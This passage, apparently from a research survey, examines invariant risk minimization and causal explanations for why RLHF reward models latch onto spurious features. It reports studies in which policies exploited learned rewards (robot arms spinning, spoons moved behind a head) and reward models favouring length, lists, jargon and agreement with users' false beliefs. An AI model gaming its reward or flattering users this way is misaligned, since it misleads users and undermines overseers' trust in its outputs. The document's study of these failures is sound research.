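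In the broadest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks of moderate size on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, not including IRM, and described the gains as marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. It fits less well for diagnosing motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. No method was best on every task, and one that did well at recognising kitchen activities scored below ordinary training on motor faults.

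Evidence from language models is more limited. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, consider IRM and V-REx hard to scale to models with billions of parameters, and they made their own data environments instead. They had GPT-4.5 write four versions of each reasoning problem, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science. They then trained a smaller model on these problems, shrinking any change to its weights on which the four versions disagreed. The model scored 79.4% on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 65.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. This result supports the general idea of invariance when researchers can construct suitable environments, but it does not test IRM.

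So the DomainBed result still seems a sensible default for large pretrained models, although direct tests of IRM on them are scarce.

### The case for invariance

Defenders of invariance have responded to both the theoretical criticisms and the benchmark results. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove that a nonlinear method can generalise to new data environments under stronger assumptions. Their method first recovers the hidden factors behind the inputs, then identifies which of them directly cause the target, and finally trains a predictor on those causes. The proof requires that the hidden factors follow a certain broad family of distributions, that they produce the inputs in the same way in every environment, and that there are no unobserved confounders. The method needs these assumptions because the IRM constraint alone doesn't guarantee generalisation,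 but they are hard to check for photographs or text.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether the benchmark datasets suit the methods. They see no reason why a network trained only on photographs should classify cartoons, and suggest more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals. Each method also assumes its own kind of invariance, and nobody can verify in advance that a dataset has it. A method may therefore average poorly over seven datasets because most of the datasets lack the invariance it needs.

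Lopez-Paz still defends the principle in his 2026 essay, arguing that networks tend to learn a simple pattern that fits most training examples and memorise the exceptions. A network can reach zero training error by classifying green images as cows and memorising the few cows on beaches, but it will misclassify new cows on beaches. This is a good reason not to judge a method by its training error, but it doesn't explain why IRM rarely wins on data from new environments.

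### What must hold for invariance to help

Invariant risk minimization requires data labeled by environment, or other information from which the environments can be inferred. The inputs must contain enough information to recover the causal features. The links between the spurious features and the target must vary across environments in enough independent directions that no combination of spurious features appears to have a stable link to the target.

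Invariant risk minimization requires the rule relating the target to its causes to stay the same across data environments. Invariant causal prediction and V-REx also require the target to be equally noisy in every environment. A hidden confounder can violate these conditions if its influence changes across environments.

An invariant predictor may use inputs other than the target's direct causes. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), any set of inputs that includes all the direct causes and none of the target's direct or indirect effects is invariant. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set only if the data environments meet two separate conditions. The extra inputs do little harm to prediction because they add no information once the direct causes are known.

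Finally, the conditions met later must result from interventions that don't change the rule that determines the target. In the driving example, broken bulbs or busier pavements would meet this requirement, but a new traffic law would not, because it changes what drivers do when they see a pedestrian. If the target is people's preferences, a new group of raters with different tastes would also fail the requirement.

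## Do reward models learned from preferences make the same mistake?

A cloned policy that repeats the previous action does well on recorded data and fails once it acts. A reward model could fail in a similar way, but this is hard to establish with human preferences because nobody can look up the true reward. Tien and colleagues avoided this problem with simulated robots whose true reward is a known formula. They used the formula to generate preferences, hid it from the learner, and then checked the resulting policies against it.

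### A test with a known true reward

In the Reacher task, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then degraded it by replacing a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave 324 recordings. They paired each recording with every other one, which made 52,326 pairs, and labeled the recording with the higher true reward in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained a small neural network on these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula to learn a reward, and trained a new policy on that learned reward for a million steps.

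A learned reward counted as misidentified if it met two conditions. First, it had low error on 1,770 pairs made from 60 new recordings, which rules out ordinary overfitting. Second, it gave a higher score to the poor policy trained on it than to a good policy trained on the true reward. Without the second condition, the policy might be poor only because reinforcement learning had failed to find behaviour that the learned reward scored highly.

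In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second for the policy trained on the true reward. All policy figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
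| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

All three learned rewards meet both conditions, as does a fourth for landing a simulated spacecraft. A reward model can therefore pass an ordinary held-out test and still score very bad behaviour above better behaviour.

In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of the arm reaching the target, but it ranked a folded arm spinning fast above both. Recordings with faster joint movement had slightly higher true reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the learned reward falls by 1 point per centimetre from the target and rises by 0.1 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the recordings differ by at most 5 units, speed changes the score by at most half a point and rarely affects which recording ranks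 higher, but a policy that spins the arm at 500 units gains 50 points.

In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head. In Itch Scratching, it turned the last section of its arm in circles while keeping the tool near the itch.

### What made the learned rewards worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the labels and the network. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied at the joints, but the reward model also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, much as hiding the dashboard improved the cloned driver. It also slightly raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, so the recordings contained some evidence against the shortcut.

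Leaving out an input that the true reward depends on was even more harmful. When the reward model for Feeding received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in 4.0% of attempts. A policy that couldn't observe the food either but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0%, so the reward model needed this information even though the policy didn't. In the same comparison, a reward model with full information led to 97.3% success, compared with 60.3% in the main experiment, so results for Feeding vary considerably between experiments.

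Imperfect labelling led to much worse policies than perfect labels did, even though the reward models were at least as accurate on test pairs. This happened with two simulated raters. One mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs and was more likely to err when two recordings had similar true rewards. The other skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor. In some cases, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one trained on less data that reached 98.5%.

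Itch Scratching remained unsolved even with perfect labels, no distractors, more data and a larger network. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the information needed to detect this but apparently learned simpler patterns instead. Performance improved sharply when the network was given one extra input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

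A larger network did not reliably help in the other tasks either. To find out why, Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards directly, using a distance called EPIC that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. EPIC first removes differences between two rewards that can't affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of states and converts it into

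distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones 0.707, and exactly opposite ones 1. The table gives the distance from the true reward for two network sizes, with the corresponding correlation in brackets.

| Reward model | On states from the training recordings | On states reached in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
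| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |

The larger network is closer to the true reward on the training states, but its scores have no correlation with the true reward on the states that matter for the policy. A researcher who could test only on recorded states would choose the wrong network. This is a single comparison, and larger networks did help in Feeding when the dataset was large. But label errors produced a smaller reversal of the same kind. In Feeding, the distance with noisy labels was 0.136 on training states and 0.164 on states reached in reinforcement learning, compared with 0.165 and 0.130 with perfect labels.

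### Two results that fit the brake light less well

The Feeding robot was misled by a causal feature. The true reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, so moving the spoon changes it. The network used the signed difference in position instead of the distance. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward contains −|d|, and the network learned something like −d. When the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth, both are −20, and at the mouth both are 0. When the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the true value is still −20, but the learned one is +20.

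In nearly all the recordings, the approach to the mouth was from the front, so they contained little evidence against −d. Removing the distractors didn't help in this task, as one would expect if the error involves a feature that belongs in the model. Masking the position would have removed information that the reward model needs, much as masking the speed reading would in the inertia problem.

The other exception is HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, where more data largely repaired the learned reward. With 780 pairs, the learned reward gave 1,608 points to the policy trained on it and 1,101 to the good policy, although their true rewards were 1,627 and 3,447. With 52,326 pairs, it ranked the two correctly, giving 191 points to the policy trained on it and 816 to the good policy. The policy trained on it still earned a true reward of only 1,237, but now mainly because reinforcement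 learning had failed to find behaviour that the reward model would have scored higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement in the learned reward to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs.

At the largest dataset size, the learned reward in the other tasks still gave a higher score to the policy trained on it. Even so, success in Feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. All the recordings were degraded versions of an expert's behaviour, so the data were less varied than the number of pairs suggests, and ten times as many pairs may not include a recording with the spoon behind the head.

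### Length and formatting in language models

Unlike these small networks, reward models for text usually learn from human labels, and they are much less accurate on held-out pairs. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models that chose the preferred answer in 61.5% of pairs for WebGPT, 70% for technical questions and 80% for dialogues with synthetic labels. These models had not learned the preferences well even before optimisation, so their errors cannot be explained only by good predictions failing under optimisation.

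Length had a large influence on all three. Its correlation with the score was 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for dialogues, although the longer answer was preferred in only 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. To see where this influence came from, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair. Confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs. Where it was high, the models mostly chose the longer answer, both on the pairs they got right and on those they got wrong. Length was apparently one of the few patterns that were easy for the models to learn.

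They also removed pairs until longer answers won as often as they lost. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. For dialogues, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so it could not have come mainly from an uneven split between long and short winners. For technical questions, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above guessing. A policy trained on this last reward model wrote shorter answers than the model it started from, and simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

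Formatting can have a similar effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. Training data with less than 1% biased examples was enough to give a reward model a significant formatting bias. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, readily exploited this bias because formatting is easier to change than quality.

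If human raters like lists too, a reward model that favours lists may be predicting their preferences correctly. To distinguish correct predictions from mistakes, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' judgements with people's judgements of the same pairs of answers. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, then rewrote the result to reverse the change. Both versions in a pair had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in the chosen feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

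The four reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people also preferred it in most pairs, and the models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The bias towards lists is thus largely present in human preferences, while the bias towards jargon and vagueness is mostly specific to the reward models.

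The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind all four reward models, annotators chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In these natural pairs, the answer with more jargon may also be the more expert one, so the models could learn to reward jargon even when it adds nothing.

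These preference rates don't measure how large a bias is. If two answers are otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.01 points for a list makes the list win every time. Under the formula for the optimised policy with β = 0.1, that bonus raises the odds of writing a list by about 10%. A bonus of one point would give the same preference rate but multiply the odds by about 22,000.

### Measurements from 2026

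Current reward models also favour agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models still favoured agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. When the suggestion was right, agreement ranged from 60% to nearly 100%. The models also penalised hedging. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

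The same reward model can appear to favour length in one test and penalise it in another. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.27 with length. But it was one of the newer models that gave lower scores to wordy solutions in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. These findings are compatible because longer answers in the benchmark may contain more information, whereas the extra words in the mathematics solutions added nothing.

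This distinction may explain some of the conflicting results for language-model judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges preferred answers with added filler, Claude preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. But when the shorter answer was an incomplete version of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on a single set of chat questions, and warns against assuming the result holds for other tasks or instructions. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that wordier answers with the same meaning still easily swayed judges that handle images as well as text.

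Tests that cover more features continue to find problems. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found several strong ones even in good models, including the Skywork model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined only 50 pairs of answers scored by an older reward model and identified six potential shortcuts, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. A reward model that passes a test for length may therefore have other biases that nobody has tested for.

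Benchmarks can hide such biases if the preferred answers share surface features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for simple features that predict which answer is preferred. Length, the number of list items and formatting markers were often predictive. In the safety questions, every answer containing a certain kind of apologetic refusal was preferred. Refusing may well be right there, but a reward model could score highly by recognising the apology without judging whether the request was harmful. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significantly predictive.

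### From biased scores to worse behaviour

None of these measurements from 2026 involved training a policy, so they show what reward models favour but not what optimisation does with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the relationship for agreement with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of answers from the reference policy that agree with the user, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. After optimisation with a KL penalty, the share of agreeing answers is

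p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

Agreement becomes more common if and only if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reference policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, p is close to zero, and even a biased reward changes little at first.

The same reward model can reduce sycophancy or increase it, depending on how strongly a policy is optimised against it. Under weak optimisation, the type of answer with the higher average score becomes more common, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Corrections have the higher average score, 1 against 0.3. If the reference policy agrees half the time, weak optimisation with β = 5 lowers the share of agreeing answers to 47%, while stronger optimisation with β = 0.5 raises it to 85%.

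Shapira and colleagues then tested whether reward scores predict behaviour. For each question containing a user's false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, although the sampled answers came from a different model. This is good evidence that biased scores can worsen behaviour. It also shows that a reward model biased on many questions can still improve behaviour on most. A model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its starting point, but that comparison alone doesn't show how much the reward model contributed.

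Mathematics allows a more direct check because final answers are either right or wrong. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* trained several reward models on the same preference data and optimised a policy against each. The table gives averages over two sets of problems for a standard reward model and two earlier alternatives that try to learn better internal representations.

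| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correct final answers after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |

The three reward models differ by about 2 points in accuracy on held-out pairs, but the policies trained on them differ by more than 24 points. With InfoRM, the predicted reward and the share of correct answers diverged sharply during training. This resembles the robot results, except that none of these reward models had a low held-out error. The reward models also gave longer solutions lower scores. The researchers think this plausibly contributed to the damage, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

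A bias found in a reward model may not appear in the policies trained with it. The Skywork model sided with wrong suggestions in 31% of Fein and colleagues' cases and penalised hedging, which could make a policy overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model in their experiment with a length penalty, and the policies they trained without the penalty became neither more confident nor less accurate. Longer training or a weaker KL penalty might have brought out the bias, but they did not test this.

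A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench produced the weakest policy. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. Five showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting, either in the original work or in a later test, and 12 reported an improvement after optimisation. The other 13 did not measure the policy's true reward, so it is unknown whether their less biased scores led to better behaviour.

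## Are reward models misled by confounding or by gaps in their data?

A reward model may favour long answers because something hidden influences both the answers and the labels, so that length predicts preference without affecting it. It may also favour them because the training comparisons contain too few answers that are long and bad, or short and good, to separate the effect of length from that of quality. De Haan et al. and Spencer et al. disagreed over much the same two explanations for errors in cloned policies. For reward models, missing combinations seem to be the more common problem, but hidden causes do lead to serious errors in a few cases.

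### The text comes before the label

Annotators read two answers before choosing one, so the answers can influence the label but not the reverse. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains why this direction matters. The correct rule for predicting an effect from its cause usually stays the same when some causes become more common, whereas the correct rule for predicting a cause from its effect depends on how common each cause is.

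*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each direction. A film reviewer's opinion influences the text of the review, so predicting the star rating from the text means inferring a cause from its effect. Suppose that "superb" appears in 60% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones. If half of all reviews are favourable, a review with that word is favourable 86% of the time. If only a tenth of reviews are favourable, the figure is 40%, although reviewers write exactly as before. In the other example, the text of a product review influences whether readers vote it helpful. Their reaction to a given review need not change when the mix of reviews does.

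Preference labels resemble the helpfulness votes, so the rule behind them is often stable. This is why Arjovsky and colleagues expect ordinary training to do well on human annotations. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom disputes Schölkopf and colleagues' view that the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image of the digit. Both views can be right, because the student has a different target in mind, the label that an annotator gives after seeing the image.

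Much of the original case for invariance doesn't apply directly to reward models. In the regression that introduced invariant risk minimization (IRM), the misleading input was an effect of the target, and in Colored MNIST the researchers chose each digit's colour based on its label. Within a single round of preference data collection, by contrast, an answer's length is set before a rater judges it. Length can still become spuriously linked to preference through a common cause or through selection, such as when the makers of a dataset keep only certain pairs. Comparing data environments may help in these cases if the spurious link varies between them.

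A model may also fail to learn a rule even when the rule is stable. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that training on limited data may favour simple functions that fit well where examples are plentiful and badly elsewhere. The students in the dialogue add that spurious features are often easier to detect than the real ones, so a shortage of examples pushes a model towards them. These problems come from gaps in the data and can arise without a hidden confounder.

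### Preference data as an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference data in the language of medical trials. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. For each person, L(x; y, y′) is the label they would give if shown prompt x with answers y and y′, which is 1 if they prefer y and 0 if they prefer y′. Each person sees only a few combinations, so most of these potential labels remain unknown, just as nobody learns how a patient would have fared on the other drug.

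Three assumptions connect the recorded labels with the unknown ones. Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the person would give to the texts actually shown. Unconfoundedness means that the texts a person sees are unrelated to that person's potential labels. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that, under these assumptions,

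average of L(x; y, y′) over all people = average recorded label among those who saw x, y and y′.

Unconfoundedness makes the people who saw these texts representative, consistency makes their recorded labels equal to their potential labels, and positivity ensures that such people exist. We can then interpret the recorded preference rate causally, as the rate at which people would choose y if assigned these texts.

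Positivity is little use for whole texts, since almost every answer a policy writes is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of underlying features, such as truthfulness or tone, determines the reward. They need only latent positivity, which means that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. People's choices involving old answers with the same features as a new one then indicate how they would judge it.

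With three yes-or-no features for the prompt and ten for each of the two answers being compared, the data would have to cover 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million. The prompt's features matter because they can change what counts as a good answer. A summary, for example, should usually be more concise than a story. Some combinations are naturally rare, since few answers are both complete and very short. If the effects of the features simply add up, a reward model can learn them from far fewer combinations, but the features still have to vary separately.

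### Two features that always occur together

Suppose that every comparison sets a long, correct answer against a short, wrong one, and that people choose the long, correct answer 90% of the time. Let the reward be

a × correct + b × long,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fits these choices exactly if a + b = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The data say nothing more about a and b.

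| a (correct) | b (long) | Long, correct answer beats short, wrong one | Short, correct answer beats long, wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| −1.1 | 3.3 | 90% | 1% |

All four reward models make the same prediction for every training example, so any loss computed from predictions and labels is the same for all of them. A million more comparisons of this kind would not distinguish them. A penalty on large weights would break the tie, but the result would depend on how the features are scaled, not on evidence. Penalising a² + b² gives each feature half the credit, but if length were recorded as 10 or 0 instead of 1 or 0, the same penalty would give length 99% of the credit. A hundred comparisons between short, correct answers and long, wrong ones would largely distinguish the models, because they predict about 90, 50, 10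 and 1 wins for the correct answer.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, prove a similar result for what they call artifacts, such as length or bold type. If an artifact is perfectly correlated with how well the answer serves the prompt, ordinary training can't determine whether the artifact influences the label. This can happen without a hidden cause. In the table, the reward model could have learned to score answers by word count even if raters looked only at correctness.

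### When the features usually occur together

Real features are often strongly correlated but rarely inseparable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of such correlations with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers are scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of answers. They chose four training sets of 15,000 pairs each that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated, and trained reward models on only the texts and labels. They tested the models on new pairs like those in training and, separately, on only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

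The second column of the table shows how often such conflicts occur at each correlation, calculated with a formula from their paper that assumes normally distributed scores.

| Correlation in training | Pairs in conflict (theory) | Accuracy on pairs like the training data | Accuracy on pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
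| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy falls by 1.7 points on pairs like the training data but by 6.7 points on pairs in conflict, so the ordinary test hardly reveals the problem. Poor coverage doesn't explain all of the difference between the two tests. Even with uncorrelated scores, accuracy was 4.8 points lower on the conflicting pairs, probably because their true rewards are closer together. The third row is the most realistic, since the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

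A formula produced the labels, so no hidden preference could have confounded them. Every combination also remained possible, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the drop as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve. But the extra data must contain conflicts. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 and found that its baseline reward models improved only slightly before leveling off. Its explanation is that more comparisons of the same kind strengthened the models' reliance on spurious features. Its proposed method also asks people for their reasons. In the example of the long, correct answers, a rater who wrote "because it is correct" would supply information about a and b that could not be learned from choices alone, however many were collected.

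### Users who write their own prompts

Hidden causes enter most obviously when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. Consider again the doctors who ask specialised questions and like technical answers. Suppose that half of all users are experts, that experts prefer the technical answer 80% of the time and other users 30%, and that experts write 90% of the specialised questions. The recorded preference for technical answers to those questions is

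0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

If someone assigned the same questions to users at random, it would be

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

Expertise is a confounder here, so more data would only make the estimate of 0.75 more precise. That number is correct on average for the people who now ask these questions, but it would become misleading if patients started to ask them too.

Training a policy changes the answers and leaves the questions alone. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, treat the prompt itself as a confounder, because it influences both the answers and the preference. But a reward model can see the prompt. If the language model that wrote the answers knew nothing else about the user, expertise could affect the answers only through the prompt:

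expertise → prompt → answers.

Once the prompt is known, the answers carry no further information about the user, so

P(label given prompt, answers) = P(label given prompt, do(answers)).

This kind of confounding therefore can't explain why a policy learns to pad its answers to the usual questions. The two sides differ if the answers depend on something about the user that isn't in the reward model's input, such as a stored profile. They may also differ if users choose which model answers them. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) deals with usage logs of that sort and treats a reward model fitted only to randomised comparisons as the unbiased baseline.

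### A test with two conflicting goals

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested the effect of users' goals using real prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The two groups wrote very different prompts, since the second group was trying to provoke harmful answers. An extended version by Siththaranjan and colleagues adds synthetic labels, so that each pair of answers also has a judgement under the other goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the goal matched the type of prompt while keeping the number of training examples at 30,000.

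The experiment compared three reward models. The first, a plain model, received the goal as an extra input. The second had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each goal. The third added an adversary, a small network trained to predict the goal from the shared representation while the rest of the model is trained to prevent it from succeeding. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

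| Training examples with matching goal and prompt | Plain, matched test | Plain, mismatched test | Separate outputs, mismatched test | With adversary, mismatched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

As matching became more common, the plain model improved on matched examples and got worse on mismatched ones. Adding the adversary to separate outputs improved results by 0.8 points at 50% matching and 2.7 at 80%. Neither modification helped at 100%, the level in the original dataset. This was because no training example showed how a rater interested in helpfulness would judge answers to a provocative prompt.

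Although Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present this as a study of confounding, they trained all three models with the goal as part of the data, so the goal was not a hidden common cause. The remaining problem is a gap in coverage for each goal. Spencer and colleagues made the same point about the imitation experiments in which the policy could see everything the expert used. Real users seldom state their goals, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their experiments don't cover that harder case.

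### Quality that the reward model can't see

A hidden cause misleads a reward model more directly when the model has only a noisy measure of quality. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulates this case. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of the content and its length. People's preference depends only on quality, but the reward model receives a noisy measure of quality and the exact length. An ordinary regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero.

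A version with simple numbers shows where the weight comes from. Let u be the hidden variable, and let every noise term be independent with variance 1, as u is:

content = u + noise
length = u + noise
measured content = content + noise
preference = 2 × content.

If the model had an exact measure of content, regression would give content a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0, so the common cause would do no harm. With the noisy measure, the best weights are 1.2 for measured content and 0.4 for length, because length helps correct the measurement. Each unit of padding then raises the score by 0.4 without changing the preference, and more data from the same source would not change that.

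This resembles the case of a cloned driver whose camera is too coarse to show a pedestrian. It may be common in reward models, since checking a proof or a medical claim is much harder than measuring its length. A reward model that measured content more accurately would reduce the problem. Varying the length of answers at random would also reduce it, because length would then no longer carry information about u.

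Biased judgements are a separate problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible hypothesis to test, that annotators' working conditions systematically shift their choices. Tired raters might, for example, favour answers that look finished. Tiredness would be a confounder only if it were also related to the pairs they see, for instance because difficult pairs come at the end of a shift. If it affects all pairs equally, it becomes part of the rule that produces the labels. Frauen and colleagues make the related point that if every label comes from a judge biased towards length, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the biased preference.

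### What the rival diagrams assume

Several recent papers draw different causal diagrams of preference data, and the differences affect what a method should do. Veitch and colleagues show this for methods meant to keep predictions from depending on a feature Z, such as length. If Z and the label are linked only by a hidden common cause outside the text, the distribution of predictions should be the same for every value of Z. If the label influences the text, the distribution should be the same for every value of Z among examples with the same label. This second condition also applies under some forms of selection. The two conditions generally conflict, and enforcing the wrong one may leave the bias in place or discard useful information.

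Neither condition fits the earlier example in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better, because the common cause in that example is a property of the text. A correct reward model would score informative answers 0.9 and the others 0.3. Its average score would be 0.78 for long answers and 0.42 for short ones, which violates the first condition. It would also violate the second, since 92% of the good long answers are informative, compared with 43% of the good short ones. A method that enforced either condition would penalise the correct reward model.

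Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) face the same difficulty in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They prove that a learner can recover the non-spurious features of a text if it has a measurement of the spurious feature and the data vary enough. But they define non-spurious features as those statistically independent of that measurement. If the measurement is length, informativeness would count as spurious because it is correlated with length.

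A second theorem by Ng and colleagues needs no such measurement and relies on differences between annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of the features, that every annotator cares about all the non-spurious features, and that no spurious feature sways them all. If all annotators share a bias, it is indistinguishable from a real reason for their preferences. The widespread human preference for lists suggests that the last assumption could easily fail.

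Liu and colleagues separate features differently. Their diagram has two paths to the label, one for quality that depends on the prompt and one for artifacts that depend only on the answers. This approach needs no list of known biases, but it assumes that whatever is good regardless of the prompt doesn't matter. Clear writing could therefore count as an artifact, while the right length could count as quality because it depends on the prompt.

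In the diagram of *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, causal and non-causal factors both point to the reward that the model predicts, so the diagram describes the trained model rather than the annotator. The method trains the non-causal part to contain nothing that predicts the labels. If length predicts them, it can't stay in that part, and only a separate limit on the information in the causal part might remove it. That limit can work if quality is visible enough that length adds nothing to the prediction, but this condition fails in Fokoué's simulation.

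*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) comes closest to the setting of invariant risk minimization. In its diagram, the conditions that produced the data affect both the inputs and the preferences, and this effect changes after training. The diagram suits recommendations whose popularity varies with season or place, but it is less suited to a preference for long answers that is the same everywhere.

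Fokoué proposes an instrumental variable as the remedy for reward hacking. With Z as the instrument, D as the quality of the response and Y as the true preference, the estimated effect of quality is

covariance of Z and Y / covariance of Z and D.

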